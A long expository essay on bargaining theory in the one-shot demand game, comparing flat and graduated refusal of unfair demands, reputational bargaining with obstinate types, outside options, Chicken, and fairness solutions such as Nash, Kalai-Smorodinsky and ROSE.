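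*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* discusses a much harsher example from critics of this way of thinking. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is safe but has a small fee. Left is free but contains a live bomb, which a predictor put there because it predicted you would take Right. If it had predicted Left, it would have left the bomb out. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and you are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict you again. Functional decision theory, a member of the logical decision theory family, recommends taking Left, because people who do so nearly always find the box empty and save the fee. But you can see the bomb, and the policy's good results in other cases will not help you.

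The loss in the demand game is only a dollar, so the same reasoning is easier to accept. But the case for the flat rule is weaker in another respect, because someone who follows the bomb policy expects the bad outcome to almost never happen, while the refusing agent in the table gets nothing in six games out of ten. The rule has to make up that loss in the other four games, and it can do so only if the players in those games knew about it when they wrote their numbers.

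### When nobody anticipated the refusal

A flat refusal rule works by changing what people expect beforehand. If they have no way to anticipate the refusal, the agent gives up a dollar and gains nothing.

A small change to the first calculation shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the probability that a flexible player recognises the agent's rule, and suppose that a player who doesn't recognise it expects the agent to yield and writes 9. The flat rule then earns 5*r*(1 − *q*), while yielding still earns 1, so refusing is better if *r*(1 − *q*) is above one fifth. If half the agent's opponents are flexible, they have to recognise the rule more than 40 per cent of the time. If they never recognise it, refusing is always worse than yielding, even if all of them would have adjusted to the rule had they recognised it.

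Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, found the same dependence in an evolutionary model. Players made either high or low offers, and either accepted or refused low ones. When proposers knew nothing about responders, players who offered little and accepted anything took over the population. Nowak and colleagues then assumed that proposers who normally make high offers sometimes learn that a responder would take less, and reduce their average offer to such responders by an amount *a*. However small *a* was, the outcome now depended on the population's initial mix of strategies, and with some random disturbance, players who made high offers and refused low ones won in the long run.

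Suppose the high offer is $4, the low offer is $1, and a share *x* of proposers normally offer $4. Compared with a responder who accepts anything, one who refuses low offers gains an average of *a* from each of these generous proposers and loses $1 with each of the others. Refusing earns more if *ax* is greater than 1 − *x*. If generous proposers have good enough information to cut their offers by the full $3 when a responder accepts anything, refusing earns more when over a quarter of proposers are generous. If they cut by only 50 cents on average, over two thirds must be generous. If *a* is zero, refusing never earns more.

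This can work even if the same two players never meet again. In the fuller version of the model, proposers sometimes know which offers a responder has accepted from other people, and they offer the lowest of those if it is below their usual offer. A refusal that surprised one player can therefore be useful if later players hear of it. In the demand game, the agent gives up $1 by refusing and gains $4 from each later player who writes 5 instead of 9 because of the refusal. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if it changes, on average, more than one later demand for every four refusals. An agent that meets each stranger only once, in private, can't count on changing even that many.

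Experiments with people give this some support. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) compared several evolutionary explanations of why people reject low offers. Some treat rejection as a mistake that survives because it costs the responder little. Turning down $1 out of $10 costs the responder $1, but it costs the proposer $8 if an offer of $2 would have been accepted. These models predict that the most common minimum people will accept is zero, with fewer people at each higher level, but experiments do not show that pattern. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that an explanation needs some way for rejecting to be an actual advantage. In the model of Nowak and colleagues, rejecting is an advantage only if proposers can find out the lowest offer a responder will accept.

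In the LessWrong comments on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a user called interstice argued that agents that bind themselves to good policies in advance will end up with more resources than agents that don't. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the post, replied that selection favours agents whom others observe and then treat better, not agents who act unobserved in ways that would have helped if others had been watching. He had in mind an agent that commits to a fair demand while its opponents fix their own demands without seeing the commitment.

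Interstice answered that a player might ask for little for other reasons, such as having read the agent's program or having learned that most agents accept only a roughly fair split. DiGiovanni agreed that both reasons were important but noted that the first can favor either side. If one side can say "I have committed to refusing high demands, so ask for less", the other can say that it has committed to a high demand. If the agent thinks that some players have done so, insisting on half against everybody is risky. In the post itself, DiGiovanni makes a related complaint about people who expect opponents to give a best response to their fairness. These people did not choose their own policy as a best response to the opponent's, because that would get them exploited, and the opponent may have reasoned the same way.

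That is a good objection to relying on the rule in all circumstances, but it doesn't change the arithmetic, because opponents who refuse to take the agent's policy into account belong in the fixed share *q*. In the demand game, the rule is still worthwhile with many of them, but the agent needs some idea of how many there are.

### Sanity checks against stubborn players

Another suggestion is to keep the agent's ordinary reasoning and add a test that rejects bad results. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, one participant wondered whether it would be fruitful to judge decision theories by how well they rule out poor decisions instead of how well they find the best one. In the demand game, an agent with this kind of test would stop just before writing 1, check whether an agent known for always writing 5 would be facing this 9, and refuse if not.

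In another argument from the thread, Gram_Stone imagined replacing the human with a program that always makes the high demand. Every agent that meets this program, however it reasons, must choose between $0 and $1, and taking the dollar seems rational. A check that rejects every lopsided result would refuse the dollar too, and would be no different from the flat rule. A more careful check has to answer the question about the agent's reputation correctly, which means knowing what people would have heard about a different agent and what they would have concluded from it.

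The proof-searching agent described earlier cannot do this, because it counts only the effects of a policy that it can prove. A longer search may not help, since no program can decide for every statement whether a proof of it exists. If the check refuses whenever the search fails, it will sometimes refuse people who would have adjusted, but if it yields instead, players whose reasoning is hard to prove things about can keep writing 9.

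## Using delay to find out whether the other side can yield

An agent that can't work out whether a player would have adjusted to its policy might still be able to find out by waiting. This is impossible in the demand game, which has only a single move, but in most real bargaining the two sides can keep rejecting each other's terms. A strike, for example, costs both the union and the employer money every week, and the longer it lasts, the more each learns about how stubborn the other is.

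In some economists' models of this kind of bargaining, some players are rigid. Such a player, called an obstinate type, always demands the same share, accepts any offer of at least that much and rejects everything else. The rest are ordinary players, who want as much as they can get and prefer to get it sooner. No player can see which kind it is facing, so an ordinary player can behave like an obstinate one for as long as it likes.

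### One player who might be obstinate

Roger Myerson analysed a simple case in his 1991 textbook *Game Theory: Analysis of Conflict*. Two players take turns proposing how to divide, say, $10. Everyone knows that the first player is ordinary. The second is probably ordinary too, but it has a small chance of being an obstinate type that demands $9. Abreu and Gul summarise the result in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000). If offers follow each other quickly, the players agree almost at once, and the second player gets about $9. This holds no matter how small the chance of obstinacy is or which player is more patient.

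Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, sketch the proof. The first player will reject the demand for $9 only if it expects the second to give in soon. Each time the second doesn't, the first becomes more convinced that it faces an obstinate type, so there is some date by which it will accept. Shortly before that date, the second player won't settle for much less than $9, because it can get the full amount by holding out a moment longer. The first player then has very little to gain by waiting, so it will wait only if it thinks the second is quite likely to give in during the next moment. The same is true of each shorter moment that follows. But the total chance that the second player gives in can't exceed the chance that it is ordinary, and these repeated chances would soon add up to more than that. The first player therefore has no reason to wait and accepts at the very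 start.

The first player ends up like the agent that always gives a best response if the second player might be rigid, whether or not it actually is.

### When either side may be obstinate

Abreu and Gul let each player be obstinate with a small probability, *z*. Players i and j demand shares aᵢ and aⱼ, which add up to more than 1, the whole pie. Waiting makes a share worth less because each player discounts the future, player i at a rate of rᵢ. At a rate of 0.1 a month, for example, a dollar paid a month from now is worth about 90 cents today.

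Once both players have made their demands, an ordinary player can hold out or accept what the other side's demand leaves. It could also propose a compromise, but an obstinate type would never do that, so the proposal would show that the player is ordinary. The player would then be in the same position as Myerson's first player, and would get little more than if it had accepted. Abreu and Gul prove that when both players can make offers often enough, changing one's offer amounts to conceding, whatever the rules for taking turns. The game becomes a war of attrition, in which each player waits for the other to give up.

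Ordinary players give up at random times, at a rate that leaves the other side indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. Suppose that i waits. If j concedes in the meantime, i gets aᵢ instead of 1 − aⱼ, a gain of aᵢ + aⱼ − 1. But i could already have had 1 − aⱼ, and going without it costs rᵢ(1 − aⱼ) per unit of time. If j concedes at a rate of λⱼ, the gain and the cost balance when λⱼ(aᵢ + aⱼ − 1) = rᵢ(1 − aⱼ), which gives

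λⱼ = rᵢ(1 − aⱼ) / (aᵢ + aⱼ − 1).

If j conceded faster than this, i would prefer to keep waiting, and if j conceded more slowly, i would give up at once.

Suppose both players demand $6 out of $10, so each leaves the other $4. Each has a discount rate of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of being obstinate. Waiting costs 0.1 × $4, or 40 cents per unit of time, and a concession by the other side is worth an extra $2, so each player must concede at a rate of 0.2. Since obstinate players never concede, a player still holding out at time *t* is obstinate with probability 0.05 × e^(0.2*t*), which reaches 1 just before time 15.

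| Time | Chance that neither has conceded | Chance that a player still holding out is obstinate | Value at the start of $10 paid then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% | $10.00 |
| 5 | 13.5% | 13.6% | $6.07 |
| 10 | 1.8% | 37% | $3.68 |
| Just under 15 | 0.25% | 100% | $2.24 |

Delay reveals who is obstinate, but a player who wants to be certain has to wait until the pie has lost more than three quarters of its value. Half of all pairs settle within 1.7 units of time, before either player has learned much about the other.

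Each ordinary player expects only $4, because conceding at once pays $4 and it is indifferent between doing that and conceding at any later time up to 15. Two ordinary players together expect $8, so they lose a fifth of the pie to delay when they could have split it evenly at the start. An obstinate player expects slightly less, about $3.96, because it never takes the $4 when the other side is also obstinate.

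Most of this loss comes from ordinary players imitating obstinate ones, since only one player in twenty really is obstinate. Ordinary players hold out because they get $4 if they admit to being ordinary and may get $6 if they keep pretending. Similarly, in the one-shot population described earlier, recognising fixed players was valuable only while informed players couldn't pass as fixed.

Making obstinate players rarer doesn't help in this example. If *z* falls from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the concession rate is still 0.2 and each ordinary player still expects $4. The only change is that it now takes almost 35 units of time to remove all doubt about whether the other side can yield.

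### Why a smaller demand can win

The loss shrinks when players can choose which demand to imitate. Suppose that one player demands $6 and the other $8, with everything else as before. By the formula, the first concedes at a rate of 0.1 and the second at 0.05. Since the greedier player concedes less often, its holding out is weaker evidence of obstinacy, and it builds a reputation for obstinacy more slowly.

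Yet both players' reputations have to reach certainty at the same moment. If one player's reputation got there first, the other player, if ordinary, would concede then, and the first would have done better to wait for that concession than to risk conceding just before it. The greedier player has to make up the difference by conceding at the start with a probability of about 78 per cent. As a result, the player who demands $6 expects $5.11, and the one who demands $8 expects $4.

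The rarer obstinate types are, the more certain this early concession becomes. Abreu and Gul show that if there are obstinate types for a wide range of demands, and they become vanishingly rare at the same rate on both sides, ordinary players agree almost immediately and player i gets a share of rⱼ/(rᵢ + rⱼ), where rᵢ and rⱼ are the players' discount rates. Equally patient players get $5 each, which is another argument for setting the limit at $5, but only when patience is equal. A player who discounts the future twice as fast as the other gets only a third. In the earlier example, the loss persisted because the only demand either player could imitate was $6, so neither could gain an advantage by asking for less.

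People seem to imitate obstinate players. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a 2014 experiment by Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer in which subjects bargained with either another person or a computer that never changed its demand, without knowing which. These subjects made the computer's demand more often than subjects who knew they were facing a person. But many still asked for half, and agreements took longer than the theory predicts. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, a set of lecture slides by Wolitzky (2024), cites field evidence of another weakness in the theory, which is that real negotiators often compromise and rarely give in completely.

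### Having somewhere else to go

Imitating an obstinate type stops being worthwhile if the other side would rather leave than give in. Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, add outside options to the model, so that a player can abandon the talks for a fixed payoff. Suppose each player could get $4.50 elsewhere, while obstinate types still demand $6. Ordinary players who become convinced that the other side is obstinate will leave, because $4.50 is more than the $4 they would get by giving in. A successful imitator therefore drives the other player away and never gets the $6. Ordinary players do better to reveal themselves as soon as possible and then bargain as if there were no obstinate types. If they are equally patient, they get about $5 each instead of $4.

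In the demand game, the agent has no outside option. If it could earn $1.50 elsewhere, turning down a demand of 9 would be its best response, and informed players would expect it to. A flat refusal rule makes the agent act as though it had an outside option worth more than $4, but it is difficult to make others believe it will act this way when it has no such option.

An outside option protects a player only if it is worth more than what the obstinate type's demand would leave them. If the type demanded $5.20, the player would accept the remaining $4.80 rather than an outside option worth $4.50. Fanning and Wolitzky therefore think Compte and Jehiel's criticism matters most when there are only a few obstinate types and they make fairly aggressive demands.

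It also matters where the option comes from, because a player who leaves to look for another partner may find one just as stubborn. Atakan and Ekmekci modelled such a market in 2013 and found that when searching takes almost no time and equal numbers enter on both sides, nobody concedes at the start. If players on one side did, those on the other would rather look for a new partner than concede. With demands of $6, two players would again get only $8 between them. In a 2020 experiment by Heggedal and colleagues, outside options made people less likely to copy a computer's aggressive demands, but didn't reduce overall waste because people walked away too often.

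*Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (Fanning, 2026) studies bargaining in which the seller doesn't know what the buyer could get elsewhere. When obstinate types are varied and very rare, the buyer immediately either accepts the seller's price or leaves, so neither side spends time testing the other.

### Commitments that may not hold

An obstinate type never changes its mind, but many real commitments fail. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* gives the example of Alexis Tsipras, the Greek prime minister, who said in May 2015 that there was no chance of his government backing down on pensions and labour issues in talks with its creditors. In July he signed a preliminary agreement that included pension cuts and looser labour market rules.

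In Tatur's model, each player announces a demand and tries to commit to it. The attempt succeeds with a small probability ε, and the other player can't see whether it did. If the demands are incompatible, a player whose commitment succeeded has to insist on its demand, while a player whose commitment failed can insist or compromise. If only one insists, it gets what it demanded. If both compromise, they meet in the middle, and if both insist, there is no deal.

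Suppose two players are dividing $10 and both demand *d*, which is more than 5. Each has an independent probability ε of being committed to its demand, and each expects the other to compromise if it is free to. A free player gets *d*(1 − ε) on average by insisting and 5(1 − ε) + (10 − *d*)ε by compromising, so compromising is at least as good if *d* is no more than 5 + 5ε. If ε is 5 per cent, both can demand up to $5.25 and still rely on each other to compromise when free. They fail to agree only if both are committed, which happens in one game out of 400, so together they expect almost $9.98.

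Tatur proves that as ε goes to zero, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two players' gains. This is an even split if the players value money in the same way and are equally good at committing and haggling.

The same 5 per cent chance of rigidity cost $2 in the war of attrition but costs less than three cents here. This is partly because Tatur's players choose their own demands, while the obstinate types in the earlier example fixed them at $6. It is also because the players have only one chance to insist, and compromise if neither takes it, so nobody can gain by pretending to be rigid for a long time.

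### Predictors with a single move

In the demand game, two agents predict each other and each write one number, so they can't delay, or compromise after their demands clash. Dutta's model in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* comes close to this game because both players make their demands at the same time. But if those demands clash, the players learn how much they would lose by backing down and can still accept the other's offer.

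The models also treat the number of obstinate players as fixed, so refusing them never makes them rarer. But some players that can predict the agent's policy may make themselves rigid in response to it, and then *z* depends on that policy. Fanning and Wolitzky list the origin of obstinate behaviour as an open question. They mention an evolutionary model by Abreu and Sethi in which an obstinate type that demands 60 per cent can survive only alongside one that demands 40.

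These models also assume that players know how common each type is and correctly predict each other's behaviour, which may not be true of agents meeting for the first time. In 2012 Wolitzky examined what a player can secure, assuming only that its opponent plays a best response to its own beliefs, which may be wrong. The player announces a demand that rises over time to make up for delay, and is bound by it with probability *z*. Against an opponent who isn't committed, the player can guarantee itself a share of 1/(1 − ln *z*), or about $2.50 out of $10 when *z* is 5 per cent. This is less than the $4 from the war of attrition, but it doesn't require the two sides to hold the same beliefs.

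Imitation works only because players judge each other by their behaviour. An agent that could read the other player's program might recognise an imitator without waiting.

In the war of attrition, an agent would be worse off if it replaced waiting with a prediction of when the other player will concede. A player keeps waiting because the other might concede at any moment. An agent that knows the date has to choose between $4 now and $6 on that date. At a discount rate of 0.1, the $4 is worth more if the date is over 4.05 units of time away. A player who has firmly decided to hold out for five units and then give in can therefore get $6 from the agent immediately, without being obstinate or pretending to be.

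## Accepting an excessive demand some of the time

An agent that refuses a demand for $6 gives up $4 to deny the other player $6, but it doesn't have to refuse every time. The other player could get $5 by asking for $5, so demanding $6 is a bad idea if it pays less than $5 on average. The agent can ensure this by refusing slightly more than one time in six.

Graduated refusal means accepting an excessive demand some of the time. Suppose the fair share of $10 is $5, and the agent sees the other player's demand, *d*, before writing its own number. If *d* is 5 or less, the agent accepts by writing 10 − *d*. If *d* is higher, the agent accepts with a probability just under 5/*d* and otherwise writes 5, so the deal fails. The demander then averages just under *d* × 5/*d* = $5, however high *d* is, and the agent averages just under (10 − *d*) × 5/*d*. The table ignores the small margin below 5/*d*.

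| Demand | Chance that the agent accepts | Demander expects | Agent expects | Average loss from failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| 7 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| 8 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| 9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

In the earlier population of 30 per cent fixed, 30 per cent mistaken and 40 per cent informed players, this policy earns 0.3 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 3.33 + 0.4 × 5, or about $3.17. Flat refusal earned $2.00 there, and yielding earned $1.90. An agent that could identify every player's type earned $3.50, and graduated refusal earns most of that without this ability. About 82 per cent of games end in a deal, compared with 40 per cent under flat refusal.

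The policy also pays more than yielding at a larger share of rigid opponents than flat refusal does. If a share *q* of players are fixed and the rest are informed, it earns 5 − 4.44*q* dollars, which is more than the $1 from yielding as long as *q* is below 0.9. The limit for flat refusal was 0.8.

### Where the idea came from

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts from a four-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Over the four rounds, each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose the other player offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided that the agent cooperates in all four. The agent would get 9 and the other player 14. An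 agent that accepts because 9 is more than 8 will get the same offer from everyone who can read its program, so Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse.

The harder case is a player who honestly believes that a fair split is 11 for the agent and 13 for itself. If each side insists on its own idea of fairness, both get 8. Yudkowsky suggests they settle for something like 10 for the agent and 11 for the other player. The other player would have got 12 by accepting the agent's idea of fairness, so it gains nothing by having a different one. By the other player's standard, the agent should have got 11, so the agent doesn't profit either. Both can accept this outcome without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate what they think is fair.

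To find such a bargain, each player lists outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for both players, but the player making the list loses more at every step. If 100 each is fair, the next entry might be 98 for itself and 99 for the other player, followed by 96 and 98. Players whose ideas of fairness are not too far apart should find a point where their lists meet.

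The demand game has no such intermediate outcomes once the other player has written 6, because the agent can only take its $4 or wreck the deal. But the agent can get an intermediate result on average by choosing between the two at random. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed this for the prisoner's dilemma. If the agent accepts 11 to the other player's 13 with a probability of 80 per cent, and otherwise defects throughout, the other player averages 12 and the agent 10.4. Someone objected that the other player then loses nothing by making the demand, and the commenter replied that the agent could easily make the other player lose a little.

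Yudkowsky later used the lottery in a work of fiction, in which children who divide 12 sweets learn to accept a 7 to 5 split with a probability slightly below 6/7. They refuse just often enough that a proposer gets slightly less on average by asking for 7 sweets than by asking for 6. Their teachers insist that the refusals aren't retaliation, since the proposer may have made an honest mistake. In 2024 Mikhail Samin extended the rule to threats and ultimatums in general.

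### How far below 5

Stuart Armstrong, another commenter, suggested giving each player what the other considers fair for it. In the example above, the agent would get 11 and the other player 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. Neither player can raise its own payoff by changing its idea of fairness, because that idea only affects what the other gets.

But neither player loses by changing their own demand, either. A commenter imagined "pirates", who do whatever pays them most and break ties in the way that hurts the other side most. If a demand of 9 paid exactly $5 on average, a pirate would write 9 and cost the agent $4.44. Lowering that average payoff by a cent is enough to stop a pirate, but it has to be lowered further for a player who would pay to do harm. Someone willing to give up 5 cents for every dollar the agent loses would give up about 22 cents to write 9, so the demand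 has to pay them less than $4.78.

Yudkowsky wanted a margin for a different reason, which was that some agents accept anything. Suppose that a fifth of agents do, and that other players can't tell them apart from those who use graduated refusal. A demand of 9 then pays 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5, or $5.80, so informed players will demand 9 from everybody. If the other four fifths used flat refusal, a demand of 9 would pay only $1.80. A small margin is therefore enough only if other players are nearly certain of the agent's policy.

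The remedy is to refuse more often. If a fifth of agents accept anything, the rest must accept a demand for 9 less than 44 per cent of the time and a demand for 6 less than 79 per cent of the time. In the population of fixed, mistaken and informed players, this lowers the agent's average from $3.17 to about $3.08, so the precaution is cheap. But if more than five ninths of agents accept anything, 9 won't be a bad demand even if the others always refuse it.

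### The same answer for every opponent

To apply the formula in the demand game, the agent needs to know only the size of the demand, not where it came from. An ordinary player who writes 9 gets less than 5 on average, and so does an agent that rewrote itself to demand 9 or the maker of a device that demands 9. None of them would have had a reason to do it if they had known the policy.

Refusing at random also works against players who disguise their demands. Disguising a demand for 9 stops being profitable once the agent sees through more than four ninths of disguises. An agent that refuses four ninths of all 9s at random, or slightly more, deters these players equally well, and they can't get around it by studying how it detects disguises. But it also turns down some 9s that nobody chose, and so loses 44 cents on average each time it meets one. If it can see that it faces a natural obstacle,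 such as a boulder rolling towards its car, it should just get out of the way.

The agent has to know what the demander stands to gain. Suppose a third party has promised the other player a $3 bonus for getting $9. Success is then worth $12 to that player, and accepting five times in nine would give it an average of $6.67. To keep the average below $5, the agent has to accept less than 5/12 of the time, about 42 per cent. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse threats outright, which makes the rule much less generous when the agent knows least.

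### Chicken

The rule makes a bigger difference in Chicken, where failure is much worse. Samin uses the payoffs given earlier (5 for the driver who goes straight, −1 for the one who swerves and −100 each for a crash) and treats a coin toss to decide who swerves as the fair outcome, worth an average of 2 to each driver.

Suppose the other driver has committed to going straight. If the agent swerves with probability *p*, the other driver expects 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is less than the 2 expected from agreeing to the coin toss if *p* is below 102/105, or about 97.1 per cent. So the agent swerves 97 times in 100, and the other driver expects only 1.85. The agent expects −3.97, compared with −1 if it always swerved and −100 if it never did.

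If one driver in ten is fixed and the others are informed, graduated refusal earns an average of 1.40, always swerving earns −1, and flat refusal, which means never swerving, earns −5.5. Graduated refusal beats always swerving until about half of all drivers are fixed, and flat refusal beats it only until 5.7 per cent are. When fewer than 3 per cent are fixed, flat refusal earns more than graduated refusal because informed drivers swerve every time and the agent gets 5. However, two agents that both used flat refusal would crash into each other.

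If a crash is equally bad for both drivers, making it worse doesn't increase the agent's average loss from following the rule. If each driver lost 10,000 points in a crash, refusing to swerve about 3 times in 10,000 would be enough to deter the other driver, and the agent's average loss from crashes would still be about 3 points. But someone in a heavy lorry who loses only 1 point in a crash will be deterred only if the agent refuses to swerve more than half the time. The agent would then lose about 50 points on average against a committed lorry driver, and might reasonably prefer to swerve.

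### Letting the other side know, and believe it

Graduated refusal, like flat refusal, earns more than yielding only if enough flexible opponents know the agent's policy. If flexible players who don't recognise the policy write 9, one opponent in ten must be both flexible and aware of it, compared with one in five for flat refusal. If nobody is aware of the policy, the agent earns 44 cents a game less than it would by yielding.

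Others also have to believe that the agent really decides at random. When it draws a refusal, the agent would still rather have its $4, so it might be tempted to draw again. This is hard to detect. An agent that claims to accept a demand for $6 five times in six, but in fact always accepts, might accept ten in a row without looking suspicious, since an honest agent would do so 16 per cent of the time. One of Samin's readers suggested publishing statistics on one's past behaviour in similar situations, but the record would have to be quite long unless others could watch the draw itself.

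If the agent uses a random number generator that the other player can simulate, the other player will know in advance which demands the agent will accept. It can demand $9 in the five ninths of games where that will work and $5 in the rest, for an average of $7.22, leaving the agent with $2.78. So the agent has to draw its number from a source the other player can't predict, or draw it after the demand is final.

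The rule also works only if the demander has a single try. Yudkowsky adds that the agent must allow for the other side's alternatives. Someone who wants one deal and, if refused, can try a second agent with the same rule has an 80 per cent chance of getting $9 within two attempts, so the demand is worth $7.22 to them on average. A player who can return to the same agent with a slightly lower demand has much the same advantage.

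Finally, the agent must see demands clearly. Suppose it mistakes one 5 in ten for a 6. It will then refuse some fair demands, and asking for 5 will pay only $4.92. If asking for 5 was the better demand by less than 8 cents, it no longer is. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) found that when players respond to claims they observe imperfectly, noisier observation goes with a greater risk of conflict. In a repeated game, the responder can deter aggressive claims if the claimant also sees what the responder saw, but deterrence may be impossible if the responder's observations are private. This makes sense because a claimant who can't see what the agent saw doesn't know whether it was refused for asking too much or because the agent misread its demand.

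### What if the other side doesn't respond?

Anthony DiGiovanni's 2023 criticism of fair demands also covers policies that refuse unfair demands more often the more unfair they are. He argues that such a policy solves the bargaining problem only if nearly everyone adopts it or the other player chooses its demand as a best response to it.

DiGiovanni argues that capable agents won't necessarily converge on a single most effective bargaining policy, because a policy's effectiveness depends on the opponent, and agents with different histories will have met different opponents. Even two agents that accept the same decision theory may model the situation differently or start from different beliefs about each other. So an agent can't infer from its own choice of a fair policy that the other will choose the same one. The two agents may also have to make important bargains before either is very good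 at bargaining.

The agent also can't rely on the other player to best-respond to its policy, since that player may refuse to do so for the same reason the agent does. A player who commits to 9 before learning the agent's policy will write 9 regardless of what the policy is. Graduated refusal keeps this player's average below $5, but the agent still gets only 56 cents on average.

DiGiovanni also objects to Yudkowsky's descending lists. He imagines two AI systems with conflicting aims, Friendly and Clippy, which the lists would spare an outright fight. But Clippy is confident that Friendly would back down without the lists. It also expects that if it uses them, Friendly will know that a clash can't do much damage and will demand more. So Clippy refuses to use them. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand if Clippy takes part, but Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would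 have demanded otherwise, which is harder than checking what Friendly does.

In the demand game, too, a softer penalty makes it cheaper to ask for too much. Asking for $6 from an agent that insists on $5 costs a player $5 under flat refusal and perhaps a few cents under graduated refusal. This helps both players who have made a mistake and those who are gambling that the agent will accept everything.

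DiGiovanni told interstice that he was arguing against people who say capable agents will *always* avoid disastrous conflict, which would require all of them to coordinate. He doesn't expect very aggressive demands to be the norm.

One of Samin's readers pointed to the same symmetry as in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma: a threatener has as much reason as its target to choose a policy that ignores the other side's. Something may break the tie, such as targets helping one another, but the reader thought other considerations could favour the threatener. Samin answered a similar worry by saying that his agents don't give way to players who have made themselves rigid. That removes the incentive to become rigid for players who know about such agents in time, but DiGiovanni's objection concerns players who don't.

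Those others add to the fixed share, as they do under flat refusal, but graduated refusal can tolerate more of them. It also earns 56 cents against each one instead of nothing.

### Deciding what counts as fair

So far the fair share has been 5, because the players are in identical positions. In general, if the agent thinks the other player's fair share is *f*, it accepts a larger demand *d* with a probability just under *f*/*d*. This rule doesn't specify how to determine *f*. In his post, Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" definition of fairness and asks what to do with it. *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 formalization of his idea, gives each player its own "fair set", the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

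Players who disagree slightly about what they deserve can therefore still reach a deal much of the time. If two players each believe they deserve 6, the responder accepts a demand of 6 just under 4/6 of the time, so about a third of the pie is lost on average. If each believes they deserve 8, they reach a deal only about a quarter of the time.

Economists have proposed several general definitions. They describe a bargaining problem by the payoffs the players could agree on and a disagreement point, which is what each gets if talks fail. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of their own maximum gain, which is the most they could gain without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point.

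One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that the Nash solution was the only reasonable one that doesn't depend on the units used to measure the players' payoffs. According to Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both have this property, treat the players symmetrically, and never pick an agreement that both players could improve on. Among solutions with these properties, only the Nash solution is independent, meaning that removing options the players would not have chosen leaves the result unchanged, and only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is monotonic, which roughly means that a player never loses when its own possibilities improve.

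A third definition takes threats into account. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* considers a standard extension of the Nash solution to games in general. In this extension, each side's fallback is to maximise its own payoff minus the other's, so a player can get a better deal by finding new ways to hurt the other. The author, who writes as Diffractor, proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value in 2022 to reduce this effect.

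For two players who can pay each other, it works as follows. Let *W* be the largest total they can produce together. For each move that player 1 could make, take the largest total still available after it, and subtract the most that player 2 could then get by replying purely in its own interest. The biggest of these differences is *S*₁, the surplus that player 1 could extract by moving first, and *S*₂ is the same for player 2. Averaging over who goes first, player 1 receives

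½*W* + ½(*S*₁ − *S*₂).

Suppose player 1 has a button that costs player 2 $4 no matter how player 2 responds. Pressing it lowers both the available total and player 2's best selfish payoff by $4, so *S*₁ does not rise and the button is useless in the negotiation.

When the players are only dividing $10, the ROSE outcome is halfway between the best agreement for one player and the best for the other. The next table compares the three solutions in two cases, listing the agent's share first. In the first case, any money above $6 is worthless to the agent. In the second, the other player will destroy $4 of the agent's savings if talks fail, at no cost to itself.

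| | Ordinary division | Agent can use only $6 | Other player threatens the agent's savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 3 and 7 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 5 and 5 | 3.75 and 6.25 | 4.17 and 5.83 |
| ROSE | 5 and 5 | 3 and 7 | 5 and 5 |

The last column matters most for graduated refusal. An agent that uses the Nash solution to decide what is fair will now accept a demand for $9 seven times in nine, up from five. The other player has raised its expected payoff from $5 to $7 by acquiring a way to do damage. So an agent can follow the formula exactly and still reward threats, because the threat changes what the agent considers fair.

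Keeping the fair point at 5 avoids this but can be expensive. If the other player demands 7 and carries out the threat whenever the agent refuses, the agent gets $3 five times in seven and loses $4 otherwise, averaging $1. It accepts that loss to make the threat worthless to players who know its policy.

The ROSE value doesn't remove the problem entirely. The disagreement point still limits what each side can ask for. If the players could also bargain over the agent's savings, the threat would raise the most the other player could extract from $10 to $14, and the ROSE outcome would be 3 and 7, the same as Nash. Threats that depend on the victim's reply also still partly work. In Diffractor's example, a move would make one player $10 better off and the other $100 worse off, and the victim would pay about $10 to prevent it. The payment reflects what the threatener could gain, not the harm it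 could do. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE outcomes, so the players still have to bargain over which one to choose.

Another approach is to stop treating every threat as part of the disagreement point. Ray and Vohra (2024) do this for bargaining among several players, where a coalition can threaten to leave and make its own agreement. In their solution, the agreement must give the coalition at least what it could get by leaving, but that amount isn't subtracted before the players divide the gains. Suppose two players are dividing $10, and the agent could get $4 elsewhere. If $4 is its disagreement payoff, the Nash solution gives it that plus half of the remaining $6, or $7. If $4 is only a minimum, an even split already satisfies it, and the agent gets $5.

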